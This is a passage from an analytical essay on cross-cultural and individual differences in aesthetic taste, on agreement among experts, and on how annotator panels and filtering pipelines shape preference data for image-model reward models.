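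A blind test could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could show posters to designers and untrained people without naming the makers or mentioning any prizes. Some posters would appear twice, and others would have small flaws, such as uneven spacing between letters. If the designers spotted more flaws and judged the repeated posters more consistently than the untrained people did, that would be evidence of sharper perception. If adding a famous name or a prize to a poster changed the designers' preferences, status would be part of the explanation. Expert taste could easily come from both perception and status.

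A designer may learn to notice bad letter spacing and separately learn to prefer empty backgrounds. To test whether lessons pass on preferences along with skill, researchers could randomly assign beginners to one of two equally skilled teachers, one who loves sparse layouts and one who loves crowded, hand-lettered ones, or to a third group that gets no lessons. Afterward, everyone would judge unfamiliar posters in private. If both taught groups got better at spotting flaws and also came to prefer the same posters, sharper perception would be a good explanation for their taste. If they got equally good at spotting flaws but each preferred its own teacher's style, the lessons would have taught a preference as well as a skill. A developer who hired annotators from either group would then get people who are good at spotting flaws and share their teacher's preferences.

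## How far do judgments of beauty differ between cultures and individuals?

If people learn taste from their families and schools, people who grow up with very different art should disagree about what is beautiful. Researchers have tested this with chords, portraits, masks and rectangles. Their results depend a good deal on what they asked people to judge and on whether they compared individuals or group averages.

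### Chords in the Amazon

The best-known evidence of difference comes from the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon who grow crops and forage. Their music reportedly has no harmony, and they rarely perform in groups. In Western music, some combinations of notes are considered consonant, or pleasant together, and others dissonant. Scientists have commonly assumed that everyone is born preferring consonance.

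In *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (2016), McDermott, Schultz and colleagues played consonant and dissonant chords to 64 Tsimane' villagers, 26 people from a small Bolivian town, 24 from the city of La Paz, and 48 Americans. Everyone rated the pleasantness of each sound on a four-point scale. The Americans strongly preferred the consonant chords, the Bolivians from the town and the city preferred them less strongly, and the Tsimane' rated both kinds equally pleasant.

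In a second study, 50 other Tsimane' and 47 American musicians heard Tsimane' songs that the researchers had layered into harmonies. The published test statistics imply that the Americans preferred the consonant versions by an average of about 0.9 standard deviations across listeners. For the Tsimane' the average was 0.17, which could easily be chance, but with only 50 listeners the true figure could be as high as about 0.45. The result is good evidence against a Tsimane' preference as strong as the Americans', but weaker evidence against a small one.

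The villagers understood the task, since they preferred laughs to gasps, as the other groups did, and smooth tones to rough ones, in which two close frequencies produce an audible beating. They could also hear the difference that Western listeners care about. In a separate test, they noticed well above chance when part of a tone was mistuned, and even those who did best were indifferent to dissonance. So people can hear a distinction, whether that ability is learned or innate, without preferring one side of it.

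Critics have mostly questioned how much follows from this. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* (2019) argues that a preference can vary with exposure to Western culture and still have a shared biological basis. A 2020 follow-up, *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians*, supports an intermediate position. Both Tsimane' and American listeners were more likely to hear two notes as a single sound when the notes were consonant, but only the Americans preferred those pairs.

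If exposure creates the preference for consonance, the preference should appear as exposure grows. McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*, scored 107 Tsimane' villagers on 16 questions about their contact with the wider world, such as whether they owned a phone, how many years they had spent in school and how many Christian hymns they could sing. The 55 villagers with more contact had a small preference for consonance, and the 52 with less contact had none. The preference was larger among other Bolivians in a town and a city, and larger still among Americans.

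The researchers registered the questions and the analysis in advance, and an earlier round in 2018 gave a similar result. But their score combines music with schooling, travel, trade and technology, so it can't show which of these matters. They chose a broad measure because they doubted that a survey could accurately record how much Western music people had heard.

### Portraits and plates

East Asians and Westerners reportedly differ in how much of the surroundings they include in pictures. Masuda, Gonzalez and colleagues (2008), in *Culture and esthetic preference*, started from earlier research in which East Asians paid more attention to context than Westerners did. They examined traditional art in museums and found that East Asian works tended to include more context, while Western works focused on the main subject. They then had people draw landscapes and photograph a model. Japanese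 participants zoomed out to show the model's surroundings, whereas Americans zoomed in on the face.

Museum collections partly reflect what collectors kept, and a photograph might reflect habit more than taste. In a final study, researchers therefore asked people directly which portraits they preferred, and their preferences also differed in the expected direction. According to *Culture and Vision*, a textbook chapter, the East Asian participants came from China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. Pooling them shows the average difference between broad groups but hides differences between those places and between photographers from the same place.

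An automatic filter could easily work against a preference like this. *SeFi-Image*, for example, used a subject-clarity score that would probably favor the tight portrait over the one with a street behind it. Masuda, Wang and colleagues (2012) also discuss cultural differences in the design of posters and web pages, which are closer to what people ask image models to make.

People may also differ in how much decoration they like. In *Less WEIRD societies show stronger ornamentation preferences*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes a study by Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues of 215 parent-child pairs: 84 from Scotland, 88 from Pakistan and 43 from two highland peoples of Papua. Parents and children separately chose between plain and decorated versions of three plates and three shirts. Papuans chose the decorated versions most often and Scots least often.

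Scottish children liked decoration more than Scottish adults did. The researchers infer that people may start out liking ornament and that Western minimalism then dampens this preference. But Scottish children grow up with cartoon plates and patterned shirts, so they may have learned their preference too. Six choices involving plates and shirts are also weak evidence of taste in general. Still, if the difference between the countries holds up, annotation guidelines that ask for an uncluttered background, as those for *Emu* did, may suit Scottish adults better than Papuan adults.

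### Masks and potters

The classic evidence for agreement comes from experts. In 1965, the psychologist Irvin Child and the anthropologist Leon Siroto found that American art experts and men of the BaKwele, a people of central Africa, tended to favor the same BaKwele masks when judging them from photographs. A year later, Sumiko Iwao and Child reported on Japanese potters who judged pairs of works for which American experts had agreed on the better one. The potters picked the experts' favorite more often than they would have by chance.

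Choosing pairs this way leaves out the works that divided the American experts, so the test can't measure how often people disagree about art in general. Agreement can also be better than chance and still be weak. If potters sided with the experts on 60% of pairs, a large enough test would count that as reliable agreement, even though they disagreed on the other 40%.

Photographs of unfamiliar objects also leave out information that people need to judge some artistic qualities. *Artists' Aesthetic Criteria* (Field, 1984) summarizes earlier research as finding considerable agreement across cultures among artists and other experts, but little among ordinary people. It then describes a year that Field spent observing three art programs around San Francisco, where teachers and students praised work for nine qualities. Only four (beauty, economy, rhythm and interest) concern the object alone.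 People have to compare a work with others to judge whether it is innovative or coherent, and they have to know or guess something about the artist to judge whether it is expressive, confident or honest.

An American looking at a photograph of a BaKwele mask can see whether it's balanced, but has little basis for judging whether the carver was original or sincere. The two groups could therefore agree about the masks' shapes while disagreeing about much of what makes a mask good. We can't conclude that they did disagree, because the test didn't include questions about this.

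### Rectangles, colors and melodies

Other researchers avoid the problem of context by using stimuli with hardly any. In *Cultural Relativity in Aesthetic Judgments* (1971), 179 British and 115 Japanese students rated simple designs and polygons. The two groups' average ratings were highly correlated, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign that culture has little effect on this kind of judgment.

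A much larger recent study gives a more mixed answer. Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025), in *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, collected 401,403 ratings from 4,835 people in ten countries, including Japan, Nigeria, Mexico and Germany. In each experiment, people rated 80 randomly generated examples of one kind of stimulus, such as rectangles or pairs of colors, from 1 to 7. The researchers then calculated how similar the countries' preferences were, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship:

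| Stimulus | Agreement across the full range | Agreement about relationships only |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Curved lines | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Pairs of colors | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Two notes played together | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Two notes played in sequence | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The last column covers only how the two parts of a stimulus relate, such as the ratio of width to height or the interval between two notes. Countries agreed on color because most liked bluish combinations, but they agreed much less about how far apart the two hues should be. For notes played together, they agreed about intervals but not about pitch; Germans, for instance, liked lower notes.

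The results gave little support to some supposed laws of beauty. People generally liked squares, and preferences did not peak at the golden ratio (about 1.618 to 1) in any country, though *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (2024) still lists it among the preferences that researchers have found to be stable. Preferences peaked at complementary colors, which sit opposite each other on the color wheel and are traditionally supposed to go together, only in the United States and France.

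Some odd national differences also appeared. Japanese participants liked straight lines, which French participants liked least. Japan and South Korea consistently had similar preferences, but the European countries and the United States didn't form a clear group. Treating "Western taste" as one thing would therefore be risky, even for lines and colors.

The low figures for melody don't necessarily mean that cultures differ. The researchers also split each country's participants into two halves and compared them. Where countries agreed little with one another, people within each country generally agreed little too. They may have differed as individuals, or found two notes in a row hard to rate consistently.

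In *Ten years of experimental studies on visual preference for curvature*, Munar and Chuquichambi report that people in small-scale societies with relatively little Western influence also prefer curves, as do great apes. But they found a larger effect for meaningless patterns than for images of real objects, so agreement about simple shapes may not carry over to pictures of things. For example, a person who prefers a curve to a zigzag might still want a jagged poster for a punk concert.

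### The people researchers usually study

Most of this research has used educated Western participants, often students. If these participants share a taste because they went to similar schools and saw similar pictures, studying only them can make a learned preference look universal.

Adding countries doesn't fix the problem if researchers recruit the same sort of person in each. The 1971 study compared groups of students. In the ten-country study, the researchers recruited all the participants through an online platform, and they acknowledge that global media influence people who are online.

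In *World Aesthetic Survey (WAS)*, Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2026) tested 31,288 people in 61 countries, along with a group of Tsimane'. Preferences for symmetry and consonant harmonies appeared in most industrialized populations but were much weaker or absent among the Tsimane'. Across the whole survey, education, social and cultural values, and economic factors best predicted how preferences varied. Bourdieu had also found that education was the best predictor of taste within France.

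### Shared and private taste

All of these cross-cultural comparisons rely on group averages, which hide disagreements between individuals. To study those disagreements, researchers need to separate differences in taste from careless ratings. If two people give the same poster a 4 and a 7, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have been tired and rated it carelessly.

Researchers can distinguish private taste from noise by having everyone rate the same pictures twice. If a person rates a poster unusually high, the rating probably reflects their taste if they repeat it and noise if they don't. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016) credits Hönekopp (2006) with using this idea to estimate how much of taste is shared and how much is private.

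The calculation first sets aside the fact that some people give higher marks to everything. The remaining variance in the ratings has three parts: shared taste (S), private taste (P) and noise (N). Two correlations are then enough to separate them:

correlation between one person's two sets of ratings = (S + P)/(S + P + N)

correlation between two different people's ratings = S/(S + P + N)

Dividing the second by the first cancels the noise and leaves S/(S + P), the shared fraction of stable taste. The private fraction, P/(S + P), is called the beholder index.

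Suppose shared taste has a variance of 0.4, private taste 0.6 and noise 0.25. If one person rated the same things twice, the two sets of ratings would correlate at 1/1.25, or 0.80. Two people's ratings would correlate at 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. Dividing 0.32 by 0.80 gives 0.4, so 40% of stable taste is shared and 60% is private, which makes the beholder index 0.6. The 0.32 alone would understate how much taste people share, because noise causes some of the apparent disagreement.

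*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports how much people agree when they rate faces, although for traits rather than beauty. When people rated the gender of unfamiliar faces, their ratings correlated at 0.87 with their own repeat ratings and at 0.79 with other people's, so about 91% of the stable variance was shared. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so about 60% was shared.

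The method will count noise from the first session as private taste if people remember their first rating and repeat it. The precision of the estimates is also hard to judge. *Warm, lively, rough?*, which used the index to compare art history students with lay people, reports no standard errors because the usual ones are unreliable for this kind of estimate, and it treats the differences between its groups as purely descriptive.

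Even so, *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* reports that private taste commonly accounts for at least half of the variance in aesthetic judgments. In 2018, the psychologist Edward Vessel and colleagues reported that people agree more about faces and landscapes than about artworks and buildings. This may be because people have similar experience of faces and landscapes but very different experience of art. Posters are made by people, like artworks and buildings, so results from photographs of mountains probably overstate how much people will agree about posters.

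Private taste also doesn't seem to be mostly inherited, at least for faces. In 2015, Laura Germine and colleagues had 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex fraternal twins rate the attractiveness of 200 faces. They attributed most of the variation in private taste to experiences that one twin had and the other didn't. If genes determined it, identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, would have much more similar preferences than fraternal twins. If the family home determined it, both kinds of twins who grew up together would have similar preferences. The result suggests that people from one home can end up with quite different tastes, though it doesn't contradict Bourdieu, who studied furniture, music and photographs.

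### Why averages agree when people don't

Average ratings from different countries can correlate highly even when people differ a great deal in private taste, because averaging removes most of those differences. In the example above, two individuals' ratings had a correlation of only 0.32. If two groups of 100 people have the same shared taste, each group's average ratings contain only a hundredth of the variance from private taste and noise, so the two averages correlate at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.85/100), or about 0.98. The British and Japanese students' averages could therefore match closely even if any two of the students often disagreed.

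We can extend the example to estimate how much a person's country helps predict their ratings. Suppose that of the 0.4 in shared variance, 0.3 is common to everyone and 0.1 is common only to people from the same country. Leaving out noise, two people's ratings would correlate at 0.4 if they were from the same country and 0.3 if they were not. The average ratings of two large national samples would correlate at 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, close to the 0.77 that the ten-country study found for curved lines.

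These variances are invented, and countries may well differ more about paintings than about lines. But if private taste varied six times as much as national taste, we would expect a correlation of around 0.75 between countries, and a person's nationality would be a weak guide to what that person likes.

People of the same nationality can also differ widely in taste. The villagers, small-town residents and La Paz residents in the study by McDermott and colleagues were all Bolivian, but their preferences for consonance ranged from none to moderate. A developer who recruited "Bolivian annotators" through a website would reach many people in La Paz but hardly any of the villagers.

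### What this means for choosing annotators

A developer might conclude that there's no point in recruiting from several countries. That would be a mistake, because private tastes cancel out in a large panel, whereas a taste that all the members share doesn't. The table uses the same invented variances to show how far a panel's average rating of a picture tends to fall from the average of people worldwide:

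| Panel | Calculation | Variance of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 people from one country | 0.1 + 0.6/6 | 0.20 |
| 6 people from six countries | 0.1/6 + 0.6/6 | 0.12 |
| 600 people from one country | 0.1 + 0.6/600 | 0.10 |
| 600 people from six countries | 0.1/6 + 0.6/600 | 0.02 |

Choosing a panel of six people from six countries instead of one reduces error almost as much as adding 594 people from that one country. But in a panel as small as the six experts behind *AesRM*, private taste is a large source of error wherever the members come from. In a large panel, almost all of the remaining error comes from tastes the members share.

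The same arithmetic applies to anything else panel members share, such as a school, a profession or a social class. Six graduates of similar design programs in six capital cities would count as six countries in the table, but they might share a taste that people elsewhere in those countries don't. Because education predicts preferences so well in the 2026 survey, a developer would probably learn more by recruiting people with different amounts and kinds of schooling, in villages as well as cities, than by adding someone from a seventh capital.

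Even the best panel in the table produces only an average, which leaves out the part of each person's taste that others don't share. A developer could find out how large that part is for posters by showing each annotator some of the posters twice. Repeating a tenth of the posters would add about 10% to the cost of the ratings.

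## Do experts agree with one another?

Because personal tastes differ, the average judgment of a small panel is unreliable. Experts might be more consistent if their training has given them the same standards, but in recent studies their agreement depends heavily on what they compare. Professional designers choosing between the outputs of good AI models agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. Specialists agree much more when the works differ clearly in quality.

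### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two people choose the same image from a pair. Random answers would match half the time, so a 58% match rate is weak agreement. Several statistics correct for chance.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two people's rankings agree. It is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four posters form six pairs, so if two rankings differ on only one pair, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0. A tau of 0.2 means that two people agree on 60% of pairs and disagree on 40%.

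Kendall's W covers a whole panel at once. It runs from 0 to 1, but random rankings don't average 0. With m raters they average 1/m, which is 0.2 for a panel of five. A short formula corrects for this by turning W into the average correlation between two raters' rankings:

average correlation = (m × W − 1)/(m − 1)

With five raters, the W values from the Human Creativity Benchmark can be converted to average correlations between raters. From the first stage of work to the last, the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.44 for advertising images and fell from about 0.36 to 0.17 for landing pages.

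Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in a set of ratings with the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled the ratings at random:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement/expected disagreement

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means even less than chance.

### Designers judging AI-made designs

Hopkins and colleagues collected 5,940 choices between pairs of outputs for the Human Creativity Benchmark, although their description of the released files lists only 3,174. The professionals also rated how well each output followed the request, how usable it was and how appealing it looked. The published tables give alpha, a measure of agreement, for each model instead of for each kind of rating, so it's unclear how much more the professionals agreed about whether an output followed the request than about how appealing it looked.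 Across the 60 combinations of model, field and stage, alpha averages about 0.18 and is below zero in 12.

A low alpha doesn't always mean that raters disagreed about a model. Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its comparisons in the first stage of landing-page design, so raters largely agreed that it was the best of the four models. But the alpha for its ratings was −0.06, which means that raters didn't agree on which of its pages were better than others.

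The raters' comments suggest that they first rejected unusable outputs, then considered how well the rest followed the request, and used visual appeal to decide close comparisons. In the final stage, outputs with the top usability rating finished in the top two 84% of the time, compared with 10% for those with the lowest. If experts do judge in this order, taste will decide more comparisons as models improve and fewer outputs are unusable, and experts will probably agree less.

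*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on narrower questions. Two groups of five professional designers ranked flyers, logos, posters and other designs from four image models. They used nine criteria, with 80 prompts per criterion. The designers came from Contra, the network that also supplied the judges for the Human Creativity Benchmark.

| Criterion | Average tau | Pairs on which two designers agree |
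|---|---|---|
| Correctly rendered text | 0.224 | 61% |
| Layout matches the description | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference (description group) | 0.163 | 58% |
| Overall preference (aesthetics group) | 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% |
| Colors match the description | 0.144 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% |
| Typographic craft | 0.119 | 56% |
| Color harmony | 0.103 | 55% |

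Designers agreed most about whether the requested words appeared and were spelled correctly. They agreed much less about typographic craft, which covers the choice of fonts, spacing and alignment. Agreement about craft was barely higher than agreement about color harmony, even though professionals can supposedly check craft. Different designers judged the wording and the craft, on different prompts, which may account for part of the gap between the two.

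Across all the criteria, the five designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs and split three to two on 46.6%. Random choices would give 6.25% and 62.5%, so the designers shared a standard, but a weak one. On average, 74.1% of the designers sided with the majority. Zhu and colleagues' table lists the average majority for random choices as 62.5%, but the probabilities in their appendix imply 68.75%, which reduces the margin over chance from about 12 percentage points to about 5.

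For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew groups of five people from older datasets in the same way. The average tau was 0.144 for people ranking kinds of sushi and 0.216 for people rating popular films, so designers agree about designs roughly as much as the public agrees about sushi and films. In DesignPref, an earlier dataset, 20 designers compared 12,000 pairs of app and web interfaces, and their alpha was 0.25. This means that two designers chose the same interface about 62.5% of the time, if each side of a pair was chosen equally often.

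This disagreement limits what any model can learn from such a panel. Zhu and colleagues tested nine existing AI judges and scoring models, which picked the majority's favorite between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' own choices reached 61.1%. Zhu and colleagues give a ceiling of 74.1% for a single designer, but that figure counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. If we compare each designer with only the other four and count ties as half, the figure drops to about 60%, so the small model may already predict the panel about as well as another designer could.

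### Shared standard or rival camps?

Weak agreement among designers could mean that they share a standard but each depart from it in their own way, or that they belong to camps with opposite tastes. Zhu and colleagues tried to determine which by looking for cycles, in which one majority prefers poster A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Random rankings would produce a cycle for 21.1% of prompts. The designers' rankings produced one for 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion, and the researchers conclude that there were no camps.

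That conclusion is too strong, because two camps needn't produce a cycle. In a panel of five, one camp must have at least three members. If they all rank the posters the same way, their ranking wins every vote, so there is no cycle. A cycle requires at least three different rankings.

A better test is to see which designers agree with each other. If there were two camps, designers would agree often within their own camp and rarely with the other. Zhu and colleagues found instead that each group had one designer who agreed least with the rest on most or all of the criteria. This looks more like individual taste, or carelessness, than two camps. But five people are too few to be sure, since many designers outside a panel could share the views of the one who disagrees within it.

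### Easy comparisons and hard ones

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found much stronger agreement than Zhu and colleagues did. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with five specialists for each of three genres. When they compared paintings two at a time, W was 0.795, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.74. They were unanimous on 42.4% of judgments, even though they could also call a tie.

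These comparisons were probably easier than the ones in *TASTE*, because the set included paintings that experts had rated good, medium and poor in a preliminary screening. The specialists also shared a tradition and a detailed rubric. For color in flower-and-bird painting, the rubric's top grade names the painters Yun Shouping and Qi Baishi as examples. All 15 specialists belonged to fine-arts academies, so their agreement may partly reflect similar schooling, and people trained elsewhere might judge the paintings differently.

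In *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), annotators without special training in art also agreed less when the two models they compared were close in quality. An agreement figure therefore depends on the works as well as the judges, and a developer can raise it by choosing pairs that are easier to judge.

Experts agreed almost completely in the pilot of TasteBench, a test of whether AI models can tell good work from bad. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, which had 250 pairs covering visual work, branding, books and technology. Three experts judged every pair and were unanimous on 247. All five AI models tested chose the experts' favorite in every pair about branding, books and technology. Only the visual pairs separated the models, with scores from 84% to 91%. Wu and colleagues say the pairs with perfect scores were too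 easy to measure anything, so they don't treat those scores as mastery.

TasteBench also drops any pair on which fewer than 60% of the experts agree. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this rule "may discard theoretically interesting contested taste". But it couldn't have removed anything in the pilot, because when three people choose between two works, at least two of them always agree, which is 67%. The rule would also keep a three-to-two split among five experts, which is exactly 60%, but it would drop a four-to-three split among seven, which is 57%. The pilot had few contested pairs because its builders set out to match a good work with a bad one. The experts confirmed the intended answer in all 225 pairs that the researchers checked.

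### Can experts explain their standards?

If experts differ, a developer could ask each one for written criteria to give to a model. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts from language research and the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals, not art or design, on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness.

The researchers edited a small language model to imitate one expert at a time, and measured how often it gave exactly the same score as that expert. At first they gave it only the expert's background. When they added the expert's stated criteria, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. Across all nine, it fell by about three percentage points on average. Adding the experts' explanations of example scores didn't help either, and accuracy was again lower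 for seven of them than with background alone.

The experts wrote their criteria after they had scored the proposals, so they may have given reasons that hadn't guided them. Lin and colleagues tried only one model and one editing method, so it's also possible that the extra text confused the model. The model was least accurate on qualities that depend on outside knowledge or values. Its average accuracy was 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. A rubric for posters might likewise work for spelling but fail for originality.

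### How pipelines remove disagreement

Most developers want one clear preference for each pair of examples, so they treat disagreement as a fault in the data. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes unusually strict rules for collecting a reward model's training data.

Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images, reaching what the paper calls an 80% convergence rate. Prospective annotators then had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs from this set. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in the main dataset, and the researchers trained the model only on pairs with a "confidence level" above 95%.

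The entrance test is harder than it looks. Suppose that 80% convergence means a typical artist gave the majority's answer on 80% of the pairs. Someone who agrees that often has a 63% chance of getting 16 or more right out of 20, so more than a third of the artists would probably fail their own test. A person who agrees with the majority on 90% of pairs has a 96% chance, and one who agrees on 70% has a 24% chance. The test therefore screens out both careless people and careful people with unusual taste.

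The effect of the second rule depends on what "confidence level" means. If it means the share of annotators who agree, only unanimous pairs would pass, because even 18 out of 19 is just 94.7%. It may instead be a statistical measure, and elsewhere the paper mentions an agreement threshold of 90%. If the rule requires unanimity and each pair has nine annotators, a pair on which 95% of people prefer the same image would have a 63% chance of passing, while a pair on which people divide 60 to 40 would have a 1% chance. Almost all pairs of the second kind would be removed, leaving little evidence in the data of what the 40% preferred or that people disagreed.

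Ma and colleagues didn't apply these rules to the images they took from Midjourney, a popular image generator. They used the choices Midjourney's users had made on the chat platform Discord as labels without any further check, so contested preferences could enter the data. Their reward model gives each image a range of plausible scores instead of a single number, to account for annotators' uncertainty and errors. But it still has only one scale of quality, so it can't represent two groups who rank the same images in opposite orders.

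### What an average picks

Developers who keep contested judgments often average them. Suppose two equally large groups rate three styles of festival poster from 0 to 10:

| | Hand-lettered collage | Sparse typography | Glossy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Group B | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Averaging the scores selects the glossy gradient, which is nobody's favorite. This could be a sensible compromise for a single poster on a shared wall, since the alternative is to delight one group and annoy the other. But an image generator makes a separate poster for each person who asks, so it could give everyone a poster they would rate a 10.

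The problem gets worse as tastes become more varied. Suppose there are five equal groups, and each gives its own favorite style a 10 and the other groups' favorites a 0. Every favorite then averages 2, so a style that everyone rates a 3 beats them all. The same can happen when each group is just one person with private tastes.

Preference pairs lead to a different result because they record which poster someone prefers but not by how much. In the example with two groups, every comparison between two styles ends in a tie. A filter like the one for HPSv3 would discard almost all of these pairs, and the reward model would learn nothing from them about which style to favor. If group A grew to 55% of the annotators, the collage would win both of its comparisons, although the glossy gradient would still have the highest average rating. Voting thus favors the larger group's choice, even where averaging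 would tend to favor the compromise.

Krea's engineers made a related argument in 2025 about FLUX.1 Krea, an image model they developed with Black Forest Labs. They accept that a large and varied set of judgments helps with anatomy or lettering, where there is a right answer. But for aesthetics, they think mixing tastes is "almost adversarial". In their example, one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings. A model could learn to please either of them, but a model trained on both users' preferences would lean too weakly in each direction to satisfy anyone.

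Their solution was a model with a definite taste. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls it "opinionated" and reports that in human preference tests it beat earlier open models and matched one of BFL's closed ones. So a model can have a distinctive look and still do well with general raters.

But an opinionated model helps only the people who share its opinion. In the example with two groups, a model that always made collages would score 10 with group A and 0 with group B, a lower average than the glossy compromise. The argument works better if people can choose among several such models or steer one of them. For Krea 2, the company's later model, Lee and colleagues built a system that lets users set the style with a reference image.

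### How much of the disagreement is noise?

A defender of filtering could reply that much of this disagreement arises because annotators get tired, misread prompts, click the wrong button or use rating scales differently, rather than because their tastes differ. Among Zhao and colleagues' specialists, individual average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5. When the same specialists compared paintings instead of rating them, their agreement, measured by W, rose from 0.697 to 0.795, so some of the disagreement in their ratings came from the scale.

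Repeat judgments can test this reply, as they do for ratings. If two designers have the same taste and make the same number of random slips, they should agree with each other as often as each agrees with their own earlier choices. Any disagreement beyond that suggests a real difference. Call the rate at which people repeat their own choices s, and the rate at which two people agree o. If slips are equally likely on every pair, the share of pairs on which two people truly have the same preference is

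(o + s − 1)/(2s − 1)

In *TASTE*, two designers agreed on about 57.6% of pairs. What this says about their tastes depends on how consistent they were:

| If designers repeated their own choices | They truly shared a preference on |
|---|---|
| 93% of the time | 59% of pairs |
| 78% of the time | 64% of pairs |
| 65% of the time | 75% of pairs |
| 60% of the time | 88% of pairs |

The top two rows use the range of consistency that Zhao and colleagues found when each specialist judged 30 pairs of paintings twice. If the designers were that consistent, noise would explain little of their disagreement. But people are less consistent when the options are close in quality, and the designs in *TASTE* were probably closer in quality than the paintings, so the lower rows are possible too.

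The designers' rankings provide some evidence that they weren't choosing at random. None of the 3,600 rankings contained a contradiction, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Flipping a coin for each of the six pairs would produce at least one contradiction in 62.5% of rankings. However, the designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, so the software may have prevented contradictions.

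The time between the two judgments also matters. Zhao and colleagues' specialists could see a pair again after ten others, or about four minutes. Some may have remembered their answer. Lin and colleagues waited about three months before asking experts to score business proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Those percentages would fit a sample of eight scores, so the exact figure means little. A person's standards can also change over three months, and a formula that treats every reversal as a slip would count that change as noise.

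Repeat judgments would be most useful for the designer in each *TASTE* group who agreed least with the others. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving such people less weight in training or collecting a second round of judgments. The second round should come first, because a lower weight would remove noise if the designer reverses many of the earlier choices, but would remove a consistent taste if the designer makes the same choices again.

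## Do experts, the public and platform users choose different things?

Designers can disagree a great deal with one another and still, on average, prefer different work from the general public. So it matters whether a developer collects judgments from experts, the public or votes on a website. In several studies of writing, experts and lay readers preferred different work, and in one they ranked human and AI stories in opposite orders. In other studies the two groups agreed, and some of the differences seem to come from how people judged rather than who they were.

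### ChatGPT against the famous poets

In November 2024, several newspapers and magazines reported that people preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets. The reports were about an experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) had it imitate ten poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath and the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky. They then had 696 people rate five of the imitations and five real poems on 14 qualities. The imitations scored clearly higher on every quality except originality, and their lead in overall quality was about one point on a seven-point scale.

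Each of the five imitations also had a higher average rating for overall quality than each of the five real poems. If authorship made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 252. But ten poems are a small sample, and each came from or imitated a different poet, so the ratings don't compare any poet's real work with an imitation of the same poet.

Most of the readers probably knew little about poetry. In a companion experiment, 90% of participants read it a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that such readers liked the imitations because they were easier to understand. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, agrees, though he thinks the imitations are terrible. He found that 42 of the 49 original imitations were written entirely in four-line stanzas, and almost all had a simple, regular meter. He adds that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem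 "may be perfectly reasonable", and that more popular poets such as Tennyson or Kipling might have done better.

No experts rated these poems, so the experiment compares the public's taste with the poets' reputations. Educated readers can also disagree with those reputations when they don't know who wrote a poem. Davis recalls a 1929 book by the critic I. A. Richards, who gave his students 13 unsigned poems. Quite a few praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, while some sneered at poems by John Donne and Gerard Manley Hopkins.

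### Two raters who read everything

For a direct comparison, both groups have to judge the same works. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, collected stories of about five sentences from 60 ordinary people and 60 AI models. Two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience served as the experts. The researchers also recruited 96 non-experts online and had three AI models act as judges. These are the average creativity ratings out of five:

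| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained raters | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| AI models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

Non-experts gave higher ratings to stories with a larger number of distinct words, which were often just longer stories. They gave lower ratings to stories that differed from the others written for the same task, while the trained raters strongly favored those stories. The AI judges followed the same pattern as the non-experts, so a developer who uses an AI judge in place of a public panel may get similar preferences, but one who uses it in place of experts may not.

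The trained raters may have preferred unusual stories partly because each of them rated all 431 stories, whereas a non-expert rated about 14 on average. The AI stories used the phrase "in the heart of the" 33 times. That repetition would irritate someone reading all of them, but the phrase might seem fine to someone who saw it once. If reading more stories explains the difference, the trained raters' judgments could be a better guide to how people will feel about a model after using it for months.

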